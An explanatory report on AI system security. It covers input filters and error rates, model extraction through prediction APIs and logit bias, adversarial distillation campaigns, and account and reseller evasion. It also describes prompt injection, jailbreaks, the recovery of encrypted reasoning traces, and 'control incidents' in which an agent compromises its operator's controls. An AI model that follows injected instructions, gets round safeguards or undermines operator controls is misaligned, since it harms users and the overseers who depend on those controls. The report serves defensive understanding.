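# Evaluating the security and resilience of AI systems: endpoint scraping, real-time input filtering and AI-enabled cyberattacks

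## What does it mean for an AI system to be secure and resilient?

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with attacks on AI systems and with their misuse. The systems that matter most here are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and produce answers one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The companies that make the strongest models mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can check requests, limit their number and close accounts. The maker of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, has none of these controls. However, anyone who can open an account can use a hosted model, and some of those people want to copy it, get past its rules or use it to attack other people's computers.

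### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted model to check the login page of her online shop for security flaws. Her software sends the request to the provider's endpoint, the network address for reaching the model. Users can reach it from an app or from their own programs through an API (application programming interface). The provider's servers check her credentials and count the request against her limit, much as a payment or mapping service would.

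The input filter then checks the request before or while the model answers it. The filter is often a classifier, a model that scores the text, for instance on how likely it is to seek help with a break-in, and flags it if the score is above a threshold. The programmer's request falls close to the threshold because finding flaws helps both an owner who wants to repair them and an attacker who wants to use them, a property known as dual use. The provider can block a flagged request or let it through and mark the account for review.

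If the request passes, the system combines it with other text. This usually includes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the company that built the application, and may include documents or web pages relevant to the task. The model receives all this as one sequence. Many models then generate a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that precedes the answer. Training also makes the model tend to refuse some requests. This is one of several safeguards, a term for any measure that stops or limits misuse, whether it is built into the model, added around it or applied to who may use it.

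Another classifier can check the output on its way to the programmer, and the provider records the exchange in a log. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes input and output classifiers as an additional layer of defence. It also warns that attackers can target the classifiers, and that a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. Staff can use the log afterwards to recognise an attempted or successful attack, ban the user and repair the weakness.

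An agent is a model that software calls in a loop and equips with tools such as a web browser. Each tool result goes back to the model as new input, so one instruction from the user can lead the model to read dozens of texts that the user never saw.

### Secure and resilient

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide that the agency is now revising, defines both "secure" and "resilient". Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) describes a secure system as one that can maintain "confidentiality, integrity, and availability through protection mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and ...". A resilient system can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, or can keep its functions and structure through change and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary.

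NIST describes security and resilience as distinct properties, but says that security includes resilience. Resilience concerns any unexpected event, hostile or not, such as a new attack, a failed data centre or a sudden rush of customers. Security also includes measures aimed specifically at attackers, to avoid attacks, protect against them, respond to them and recover from them.

An input filter may break down under heavy load. If the provider has set up the system to send requests straight to the model whenever the filter is down, an attacker only needs to wait for an outage or cause one. The system degrades safely if it instead declines sensitive subjects until the filter is back. Customers then lose some service during the outage, but the protection holds.

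Confidentiality means that only those with a right to information can access it. For an AI system, that information may be a customer's documents, the training data or the model itself. Model extraction, the reconstruction of a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers, is therefore a breach of confidentiality. (Vassilev and colleagues classify it under "privacy", the term that machine-learning researchers tend to use.) Integrity means that the system does what it is meant to do. An attacker can violate it by planting text in a web page that causes an assistant to summarise the page falsely. Availability means that legitimate users get timely service. An attacker can also use planted text to reduce availability, for example by instructing the model to work through a long and pointless task before it answers.

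These concepts come from ordinary computer security and don't fit one kind of abuse well. Someone who gets a chatbot to write malicious software doesn't steal anything from the provider, falsify other people's answers or slow anyone down. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add a separate attacker aim, misuse enablement, which means deliberately getting around the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use. The phrase "unauthorized access and use" in the 2023 definition is broad enough to cover this.

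### Threat models

No system is secure against every attacker. A threat model specifies which attackers a defence should withstand, including who they are, what access and budget they have, and what they want. Without one, the claim that a filter "stops attacks" means little, because a filter that stops a curious customer with a few hours to spend may not stop a criminal group with a thousand accounts.

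In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort access by what the attacker controls. Most outsiders have query access, so they can send requests and see answers. Some also control a resource that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Others can alter the model's parameters or part of its training data. An attacker's knowledge varies independently of access. A white-box attacker knows the system in full, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the endpoint returns, and many real cases lie between. An attacker's budget is harder to define, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that someone with more time, resources or luck would find. NIST (2026) opened a draft successor to the taxonomy for comment in November 2026. The draft keeps these dimensions and concentrates on attacks against agents.

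Three abuses of hosted models call for three different threat models. The first is copying through endpoint scraping, in which an attacker collects a model's answers automatically and without authorisation, posing as one customer or many. The attacker needs only query access and spends money mainly on the volume of queries. The usual purpose is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner is called adversarial distillation. Each request may be harmless on its own, because the abuse consists of collecting the answers in bulk.

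Manipulation works through the content of the input. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its rules forbid, and a universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works across most or all forbidden requests. The attacker in both cases is the user. In prompt injection, the attacker is typically a third party who hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to sort her email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward certain emails to a stranger, which makes the user the victim if the model follows it. NIST's taxonomy calls this "indirect prompt injection" because it also counts some inputs from the user as injections.

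When attackers use a model against others, the damage occurs outside the AI system. An attacker might ask for help breaking into a network or writing malicious code, and the target may be a hospital that has never bought an AI product. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, NIST's draft profile for cybersecurity and AI treats securing AI systems, thwarting AI-enabled attacks and using AI for defence as separate areas of work.

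In practice, one kind of abuse can enable another. An attacker may need to jailbreak a model before it will help with an intrusion. Someone who has extracted a model's parameters can study them to prepare stronger attacks on the original, and can run the copy without the original's filters.

AI systems can also fail without an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, undirected by its operator or an adversary, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's controls. (A recent executive order tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that an action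 resulting from prompt injection counts as instructed under this definition, so it belongs with the attacks. The distinction matters for testing because a filter that looks for malicious requests can't detect a control incident if no one made such a request.

### Why ordinary security testing falls short

Conventional security testers look for errors in code, such as a missing permission check or a form that accepts input it should reject. Once developers fix an error, testers can repeat the test to confirm the fix. Providers of AI models need this testing as much as any other company, since attackers can also break into an AI service with a stolen password. But this testing does not catch an attack that consists of a polite, well-formed request in plain English.

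In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, the attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a surname as a command. Current language models, by contrast, do not enforce a security boundary between an application's instructions and untrusted content, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He explains, in a passage reproduced in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, that this is because the model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

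Testers face two practical difficulties. First, the same request can be worded in countless ways, in any language or encoding the model can handle, so a fix for one wording may not work on another. Second, the wording itself may be harmless. A programmer asking about her own login page and a thief asking about the same page can send identical sentences, so no one can tell them apart from the text alone.

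TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. He advises treating the model as a "confusable deputy" and designing the surrounding system so that a compromised output can do only limited harm. In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that as long as a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. The result does not establish how long that prompt takes to find, and they defend testing because it can close off many routes and raise the effort of a successful attack beyond what most attackers can or will spend. Resilience also matters, because a provider who expects some attacks to succeed has to plan what to do immediately afterwards.

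Tests must allow for attackers who learn. New defences often look strong but fail quickly against an attack their designers did not foresee, so Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it as well. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Red-teaming is the wider practice of having people or programs attack a system with permission.

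### The basic error rates

Filter test results are given as rates because no test ends in a simple pass. In a hypothetical example, a tester sends 100 forbidden requests and 10,000 legitimate ones through a filter. The model then answers or refuses each request the filter lets through.

| | Flagged and blocked | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 90 | 10 (the model refuses 6 and complies with 4) | 100 |
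| Legitimate requests | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of forbidden requests that the filter flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags, here 50 of 10,000, or 0.5%. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. Ten attempts got past the filter, but only four produced the forbidden help, so the rate is 4%. This rate measures the filter and the model together.

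A lower threshold would catch more forbidden requests but also block more honest customers, so either rate means little without the other. Engineers plot the two rates against each other, over all possible thresholds, in a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

A filter with a low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms when legitimate requests far outnumber forbidden ones. Suppose the same filter receives a million legitimate requests and only 100 forbidden ones. It now raises 5,090 flags, of which 5,000, or 98%, are for legitimate requests. A low success rate per attack can also mislead, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 50 attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one success. A provider that reads the log and closes the account after the fifth attempt lowers that chance without changing the filter.

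### Capabilities, safeguards and organisations

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft for public comment, covers one such measurement, uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. In July 2026 NIST also launched a platform that grades models' performance in selected areas on data it supplies only for this purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Safeguards interfere with capability tests because a model that does badly on a hacking exercise may lack the skill or may have refused to use it. To tell which, the tester needs a version that does not refuse.

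A safeguard test measures how often attackers get past a model's protections and how much effort it takes them. The result matters more for more capable models. A filter that attackers can bypass does little damage if the model behind it cannot write working attack code, but upgrading the model can suddenly make the same weakness serious.

Auditors examine the organisation. They ask who may switch a filter off, whether anybody reads the log and how quickly staff act on a report. They then compare the answers with written criteria, such as the call in NIST's framework to evaluate security and resilience, or the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. An audit can draw on the other two kinds of test but does not replace them, because a company may have complete red-teaming procedures and still have a filter that the red team bypasses every time.

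## How can a model be copied through its endpoint?

Someone with query access to a hosted model can try to copy it by working out its parameters, the numbers set during training, from its answers, or by training another model to give similar answers. Researchers have recovered every parameter of some small statistical models but only a small part of commercial language models, so a company that wants its own version of a leading chatbot is more likely to train one on the chatbot's answers.

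### Solving for the parameters

By 2016 several cloud companies let customers train a model on their own data, and some let customers charge others for the model's predictions. The services usually returned a confidence value with each prediction, such as 80% for "approve". *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could use these values to compute a model's parameters.

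Logistic regression is the easiest case. The model multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, called the bias, and converts the total into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)))

The odds are p / (1 − p). Taking their logarithm undoes the conversion and leaves an expression that is linear in the inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

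The attacker chooses the inputs and sees p, so each query gives one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 independent queries are enough to find them all.

Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. Its two inputs are x₁, which is 1 if the applicant owns a home, and x₂, which is 1 if the applicant has ever missed a payment. The attacker invents three applicants.

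| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.405 | b = 0.405 |
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 1.386 | w₁ + b = 1.386 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −1.099 | w₂ + b = −1.099 |

Subtracting b gives w₁ = 0.981 and w₂ = −1.504. The attacker can now score people without querying the lender's model. A homeowner who has missed a payment has log-odds of 0.405 + 0.981 − 1.504 = −0.118, or a repayment probability of 47%, the same figure the lender's model would return. The queries have to be independent because a query whose result follows from the earlier ones adds no information. For example, if x₁ were the number of homes, querying (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would leave w₂ unknown.

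Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models that they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon. Copying one model took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. A decision tree, which sorts each case through a series of questions, has no such equations, but they used the confidence values to tell its branches apart. They copied two trees on another service, BigML, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. Hiding the confidence values did not prevent extraction. Using only the predicted labels, they still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

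### The last layer of a language model

These methods do not scale to large language models, which have many layers with nonlinear steps between them. The last layer is an exception because it is linear. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) started from this layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* and were the first to extract precise information about the parameters of a commercial language model.

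Just before the last layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. Width tends to rise with the total number of parameters. The last layer multiplies the list by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to give each token a score. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

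A toy model shows why the scores reveal the width, h. Suppose h is 2, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the last layer turns the two numbers a and b into the scores a, b and a + b. The third score is always the sum of the other two, so if an attacker plots the outputs in three dimensions, they all lie on one plane, however many prompts the attacker tries. A plane has two dimensions, so the width is 2. In a real model, the scores likewise fill only an h-dimensional part of a much larger space. The attacker collects outputs until new ones are combinations of old ones, then counts the independent directions to find h.

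Rounding errors distort this count, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how far a set of points extends in each direction. For Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the measured extent dropped sharply at almost exactly the 2,048th direction. The method estimated the width to within one for five of six open-weight models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

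The same calculation recovers the matrix W, but only in the form W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. Multiplying W by G and the hidden numbers by the inverse of G leaves every output unchanged, so no one can tell from the outputs alone which version the provider has. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement by Carlini's team that narrows G down to a rotation or reflection. The refinement relies on the model's final normalisation step, which places the hidden numbers on a sphere. The 2026 paper also analyses the model one layer deeper, where the shape of the recovered data can reveal a bottleneck that counting directions misses.

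No commercial API returned all the scores directly. But OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. The team could reconstruct the full list by combining the two. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed both widths and asked the team not to publish them. The team did not extract the last layer of either version, but estimated that it would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

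OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues discuss several options, including removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, adding noise to the scores, and refusing requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. Refusing the combination would make the attack about ten times as expensive but would not prevent it, because the team also found ways to reconstruct the scores from logit bias alone. Every option makes the API less useful to legitimate customers, some of whom use logit bias to control the format of an answer.

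The stolen layer has little immediate use. The researchers who extracted it saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model, and they left open whether the attack is a greater threat than distillation. They distinguish fidelity, where the copy gives the same output as the original on every input, from accuracy, where it only has to perform as well on some set of tasks. A competitor who wants a good coding assistant needs accuracy, and can get closer to it without knowing any of the model's parameters.

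### Learning from a teacher's answers

Distillation is common and often authorised. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and some, including OpenAI, offer business customers tools for it. A developer can use it to copy particular skills by choosing what to ask the teacher model and how often.

During training, software adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its target. Let cₜ be the prompt together with the part of the answer before position t. Let T(v | cₜ) be the probability that the teacher gives to token v at that position, and S(v | cₜ) the student's probability for the same token. If the copier has the teacher's probabilities, the loss is:

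L(match) = − Σₜ Σᵥ T(v | cₜ) · log S(v | cₜ)

The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary and the outer sum over the positions in the answer. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the copier has only the text, in which the teacher produced token yₜ at position t, the loss shrinks to:

L(text) = − Σₜ log S(yₜ | cₜ)

Suppose the answer so far is "The login page has a", and the teacher assigns 60% to "flaw", 30% to "bug" and 10% to "weakness". The student assigns them 50%, 25% and 25%. The matching loss at this position is 0.6 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.386 + 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.970, and reducing it moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. If the copier sees only that the teacher wrote "flaw", the loss is 0.693, and reducing it moves "flaw" towards 100%. The text doesn't show that "bug" was half as likely as "flaw" or that "weakness" was possible.

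The text is in effect a single random draw from the teacher's probabilities at each position. If the copier could repeat the draw many times at the same position, the average text loss would approach 0.970 and the student would learn the same thing as it would from the probabilities. The same context rarely recurs in long answers, so the copier needs more text to make up for the missing probabilities.

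Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean originally described it in 2015 is impossible through an API because providers don't return the probabilities it needs. He prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data. Even before the changes of 2024, the best method Carlini and colleagues found needed one query for every four scores. At that rate, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 queries to copy the full set of probabilities for a single output token.

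A student model can still learn a good deal from text alone. In an early demonstration in 2023, a Stanford group trained Alpaca on 52,000 outputs from an OpenAI model for about $600. Alpaca could then follow instructions in a similar way to the OpenAI model. The $600 excluded the most expensive part of the work, because the group started from a LLaMA model that Meta had already trained on a vast amount of text.

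For some skills, the working is the most useful part of a model's answers for training a copy. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a student model on 10,000 answers from a larger model of the same family, then repeated the training with the working removed. The student scored 67.8% on a mathematics test when trained with the working and 31.4% when trained without it. Removing the working did not lower its programming score. Jiang's explanation is that a program already contains the reasoning behind it, while a final numerical answer does not.

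### The teacher as a grader

A copier can also have the teacher grade the student's work during reinforcement learning, in which the student tries a task repeatedly and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. Ordinary software can check a sum or run a program against tests, but a strong model can also judge things that software can't easily check, such as whether a security report is clear and complete.

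For example, the student writes four reviews of the same login page. The copier sends them to the teacher with a marking scheme, and the teacher scores them 3, 8, 5 and 4 out of ten, an average of 5. A common form of reinforcement learning uses each score's distance from the average (−2, +3, 0 and −1) to make the second review more likely and the first and fourth less likely. The student learns the teacher's standard of quality without seeing a review by the teacher or having to imitate its wording.

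OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, includes judgments about which answers are better, and why, in its list of data a student model can learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, of using Anthropic's Claude models as graders. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek connected Claude directly to a reinforcement learning run, because the requests came from many scattered accounts. A copier can avoid a direct connection by first collecting many grades and then training a separate grader on them.

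### How much does a copier gain?

The student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can get and how much computing power they have for training, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body. With plenty of both, the gain can be large. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, as Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports. However, DeepSeek owned the teacher, while an outsider has to pay for or disguise the requests and usually doesn't see the full reasoning trace.

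OpenAI's study tested how much a teacher model's hidden reasoning traces help a student model learn from it. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained student on a teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One version learned from what users normally see, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the exchanges with tools. The other had the teacher's exact reasoning traces, and it usually did better on cybersecurity benchmarks.

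The researchers then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, and the advantage became less consistent. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student with the exact traces stayed ahead only at the largest inference budget tested (the computation a model may use while it works on a task), and the other student did better at smaller ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* gives an account slightly more favourable to the traces, in which the advantage persisted at "higher" budgets. Larger budgets may favour the exact traces because a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough compute to finish.

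OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results support this for a copier who stops after fine-tuning or who can run a lot of inference, as a serious attacker might. They support it less for a copier who continues with reinforcement learning and runs the student with little inference. Both students learned from the teacher, so the comparison measures how much exact traces add to ordinary outputs, but not how much ordinary outputs help on their own. A copier who never sees a trace may still gain a lot.

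People also disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese laboratories. Anthropic accused three of these laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lambert considers Anthropic's concern fair but thinks that people overrate distillation. He estimates that the two largest collections came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. That is enough to improve a model noticeably, given that Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of such examples for fine-tuning. DeepSeek collected about 150,000 exchanges, which he considers negligible. This part of his argument is now out of date, since Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

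Lambert's other arguments don't depend on the volume. He points out that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, and that finding out which ones help is a research problem. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports him. It reports that training several students on other models' replies to everyday requests often lowered their scores on unrelated tests, including mathematics. A little training to restore a student's original style of reasoning recovered most of the loss, so the damage was mostly shallow. A competent laboratory could probably repair it if they noticed the problem.

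He also argues that reinforcement learning limits what a copier can take. The best models now need a lot of it, and the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another model's outputs can't replace them. Hindustan Times draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trend. It reports that American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, and argues that a copier can pick up the resulting skills from the finished model's answers. The two positions are compatible if distillation gives the student a better starting point and reinforcement learning still has to do the rest. OpenAI's result fits this reading, since an advantage from fine-tuning shrank once both students had learned from their own attempts.

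The sharpest disagreement is over how much time distillation saves Chinese laboratories. Researchers put Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. On that estimate, distillation saves up to about six months. Khan's figure can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without distillation, and Lambert doubts that anyone can easily express the effect as a time gap. But Lambert also gives a reason why the effect could be large, which is that Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips and buying answers through an API lets them use someone else's.

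It's also unclear whether a laboratory can surpass another's model by copying it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because distillation could help close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. Lambert answers this kind of argument by citing Claude Sonnet, which for a time outperformed the larger Claude Opus. He believes Sonnet owed much to distillation from Opus.

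### Do safeguards survive copying?

The provider's input filter, account checks and log don't apply to the student, because the copier runs it elsewhere. The student may learn to refuse certain requests if its training data includes the teacher's refusals, but the copier chooses that data and can leave them out.

Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI both warn that a student model can acquire a teacher model's abilities without its protections. OpenAI adds that the copier may not need to ask for anything forbidden. Programming and defensive security work is dual use, so a student trained on many harmless answers may learn skills that also help an attacker, even if a filter blocks every request for attack code.

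These arguments about risk are plausible, and there is some experimental evidence on the refusals. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash as a teacher for financial reasoning. On 76 pairs of questions, the teacher's censorship score was 45 points higher for topics sensitive in China than for matched controls. The student models became better at finance but showed no more of this censorship than the American model they had started from. So student models don't always inherit a teacher's refusals when the training data are about something else.

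However, Yu and colleagues work for CTGT, a company that offers AI for finance, and they studied only political censorship in one field of work, so their result may not hold for refusals of dangerous requests. It also suggests that the student's starting model matters, since a student that already refuses to help with break-ins might keep refusing after learning from a model that programs better. OpenAI reported results only for the student's cyber skills. A fuller test would train a student on harmless programming answers, then measure how well it can attack a practice network and how often it refuses to try.

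## Who has been copying frontier models, and how good is the evidence?

American AI companies and the US government have accused at least six Chinese companies of adversarial distillation. There is fairly good evidence that some of them collected answers in bulk through fraudulent accounts, but much weaker evidence that any particular Chinese model owes its performance to those answers. The accusers hold nearly all the records and have mostly published totals and conclusions, so outsiders can check only a few of the claims.

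### The accusations of February 2026

In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's app topped the iPhone charts, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation. DeepSeek was one of the companies OpenAI investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The law and policy journal Just Security reports that OpenAI made a more specific accusation in February 2026, when it told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* adds that OpenAI described attempts to recreate the whole process of training a model, and that Google published its own evidence that month.

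Anthropic gave the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three laboratories.

| Company | Exchanges | Aim of the requests | Link to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe versions of sensitive questions | request metadata that led to specific researchers |
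| Moonshot AI (Kimi models) | over 3.4 million | agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use | request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to what a copier gains. DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but some of its prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives the copier training examples that include the reasoning. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the censorship-safe material to train its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden topics.

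Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but usually each decides separately.

### The campaigns of mid-2026

In late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). By September, Anthropic's total for Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, was nearly 200 million exchanges, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. That total was more than ten times the February figure.

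Anthropic's September threat report also describes Moonshot relaying almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Each account sent an average of about 56 requests, or fewer than six a day, no more than an ordinary customer might send. A copier who forwards customers' requests also doesn't have to invent prompts, and gets answers to questions people really ask.

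Anthropic says that Moonshot also recovered Claude's hidden reasoning traces. Some providers encrypt the trace and send it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request, so that the provider doesn't have to store it. The customer can't read the encrypted trace. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved the encrypted traces and got Claude to turn them back into readable text in new sessions.

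OpenAI found a similar campaign against its own models in July. In one method, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September. OpenAI says they didn't break the encryption or get into a database. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and says it had fully disrupted this activity by 28 July.

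OpenAI attributed only a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor. The 15,000 users may therefore include some with no link to Moonshot. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI didn't say how many users had links to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded.

### The joint advisory

Also in September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

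The advisory also states that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

According to the agencies, the companies reach American models through the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, and aggregators. Aggregators offer many companies' models over one connection and strip out details about the user. The companies also use "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that get around the providers' ban on customers in China. Teams of developers share premium subscriptions that their company has bought in bulk. If a provider blocks one route, software switches the requests to another.

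The agencies recommend three immediate actions. Providers should look for abnormal prompts, accounts and patterns of use. They should subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. They should also share information with cloud platforms and aggregators, because when a copier spreads requests over several services, each service can see only part of the campaign.

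The advisory is weaker as evidence than as a list of routes and defences. Its attribution section lists models and skills for each company but does not explain how the agencies know. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but they include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, or the agencies may have the period wrong. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so Moonshot would not have needed OpenAI's endpoint to copy it.

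The agencies also argue that the campaigns' scale and sophistication show that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development. This doesn't follow, because the volume of answers a company collects doesn't show how much those answers improved its models.

### From accounts to a company

To attribute a campaign, an investigator must show that many accounts have one operator and then identify that operator. Payment and timing help with the first step. If 300 accounts use the same few payment cards, start and stop within seconds of each other, and send requests built on one template, they most likely have a single operator. Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing among the DeepSeek accounts, and concluded that the operator was spreading the work across accounts to increase throughput and avoid detection.

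To identify the operator, an investigator also needs a link to something outside the accounts, such as an internet address that belongs to a company's network. The metadata sent with a request can also provide a link. For example, a coding tool might send the name of its working folder, which might contain a developer's username. Anthropic doesn't say which details it relied on, but it claims high confidence in all three attributions. It says other companies confirmed some of them after seeing the same actors on their own platforms.

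Resellers make both steps harder. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a laboratory there has to go through a proxy service. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The accounts in such a network share an operator, but that operator is the reseller, so an investigator who attributes all of their traffic to one laboratory will get too high a total.

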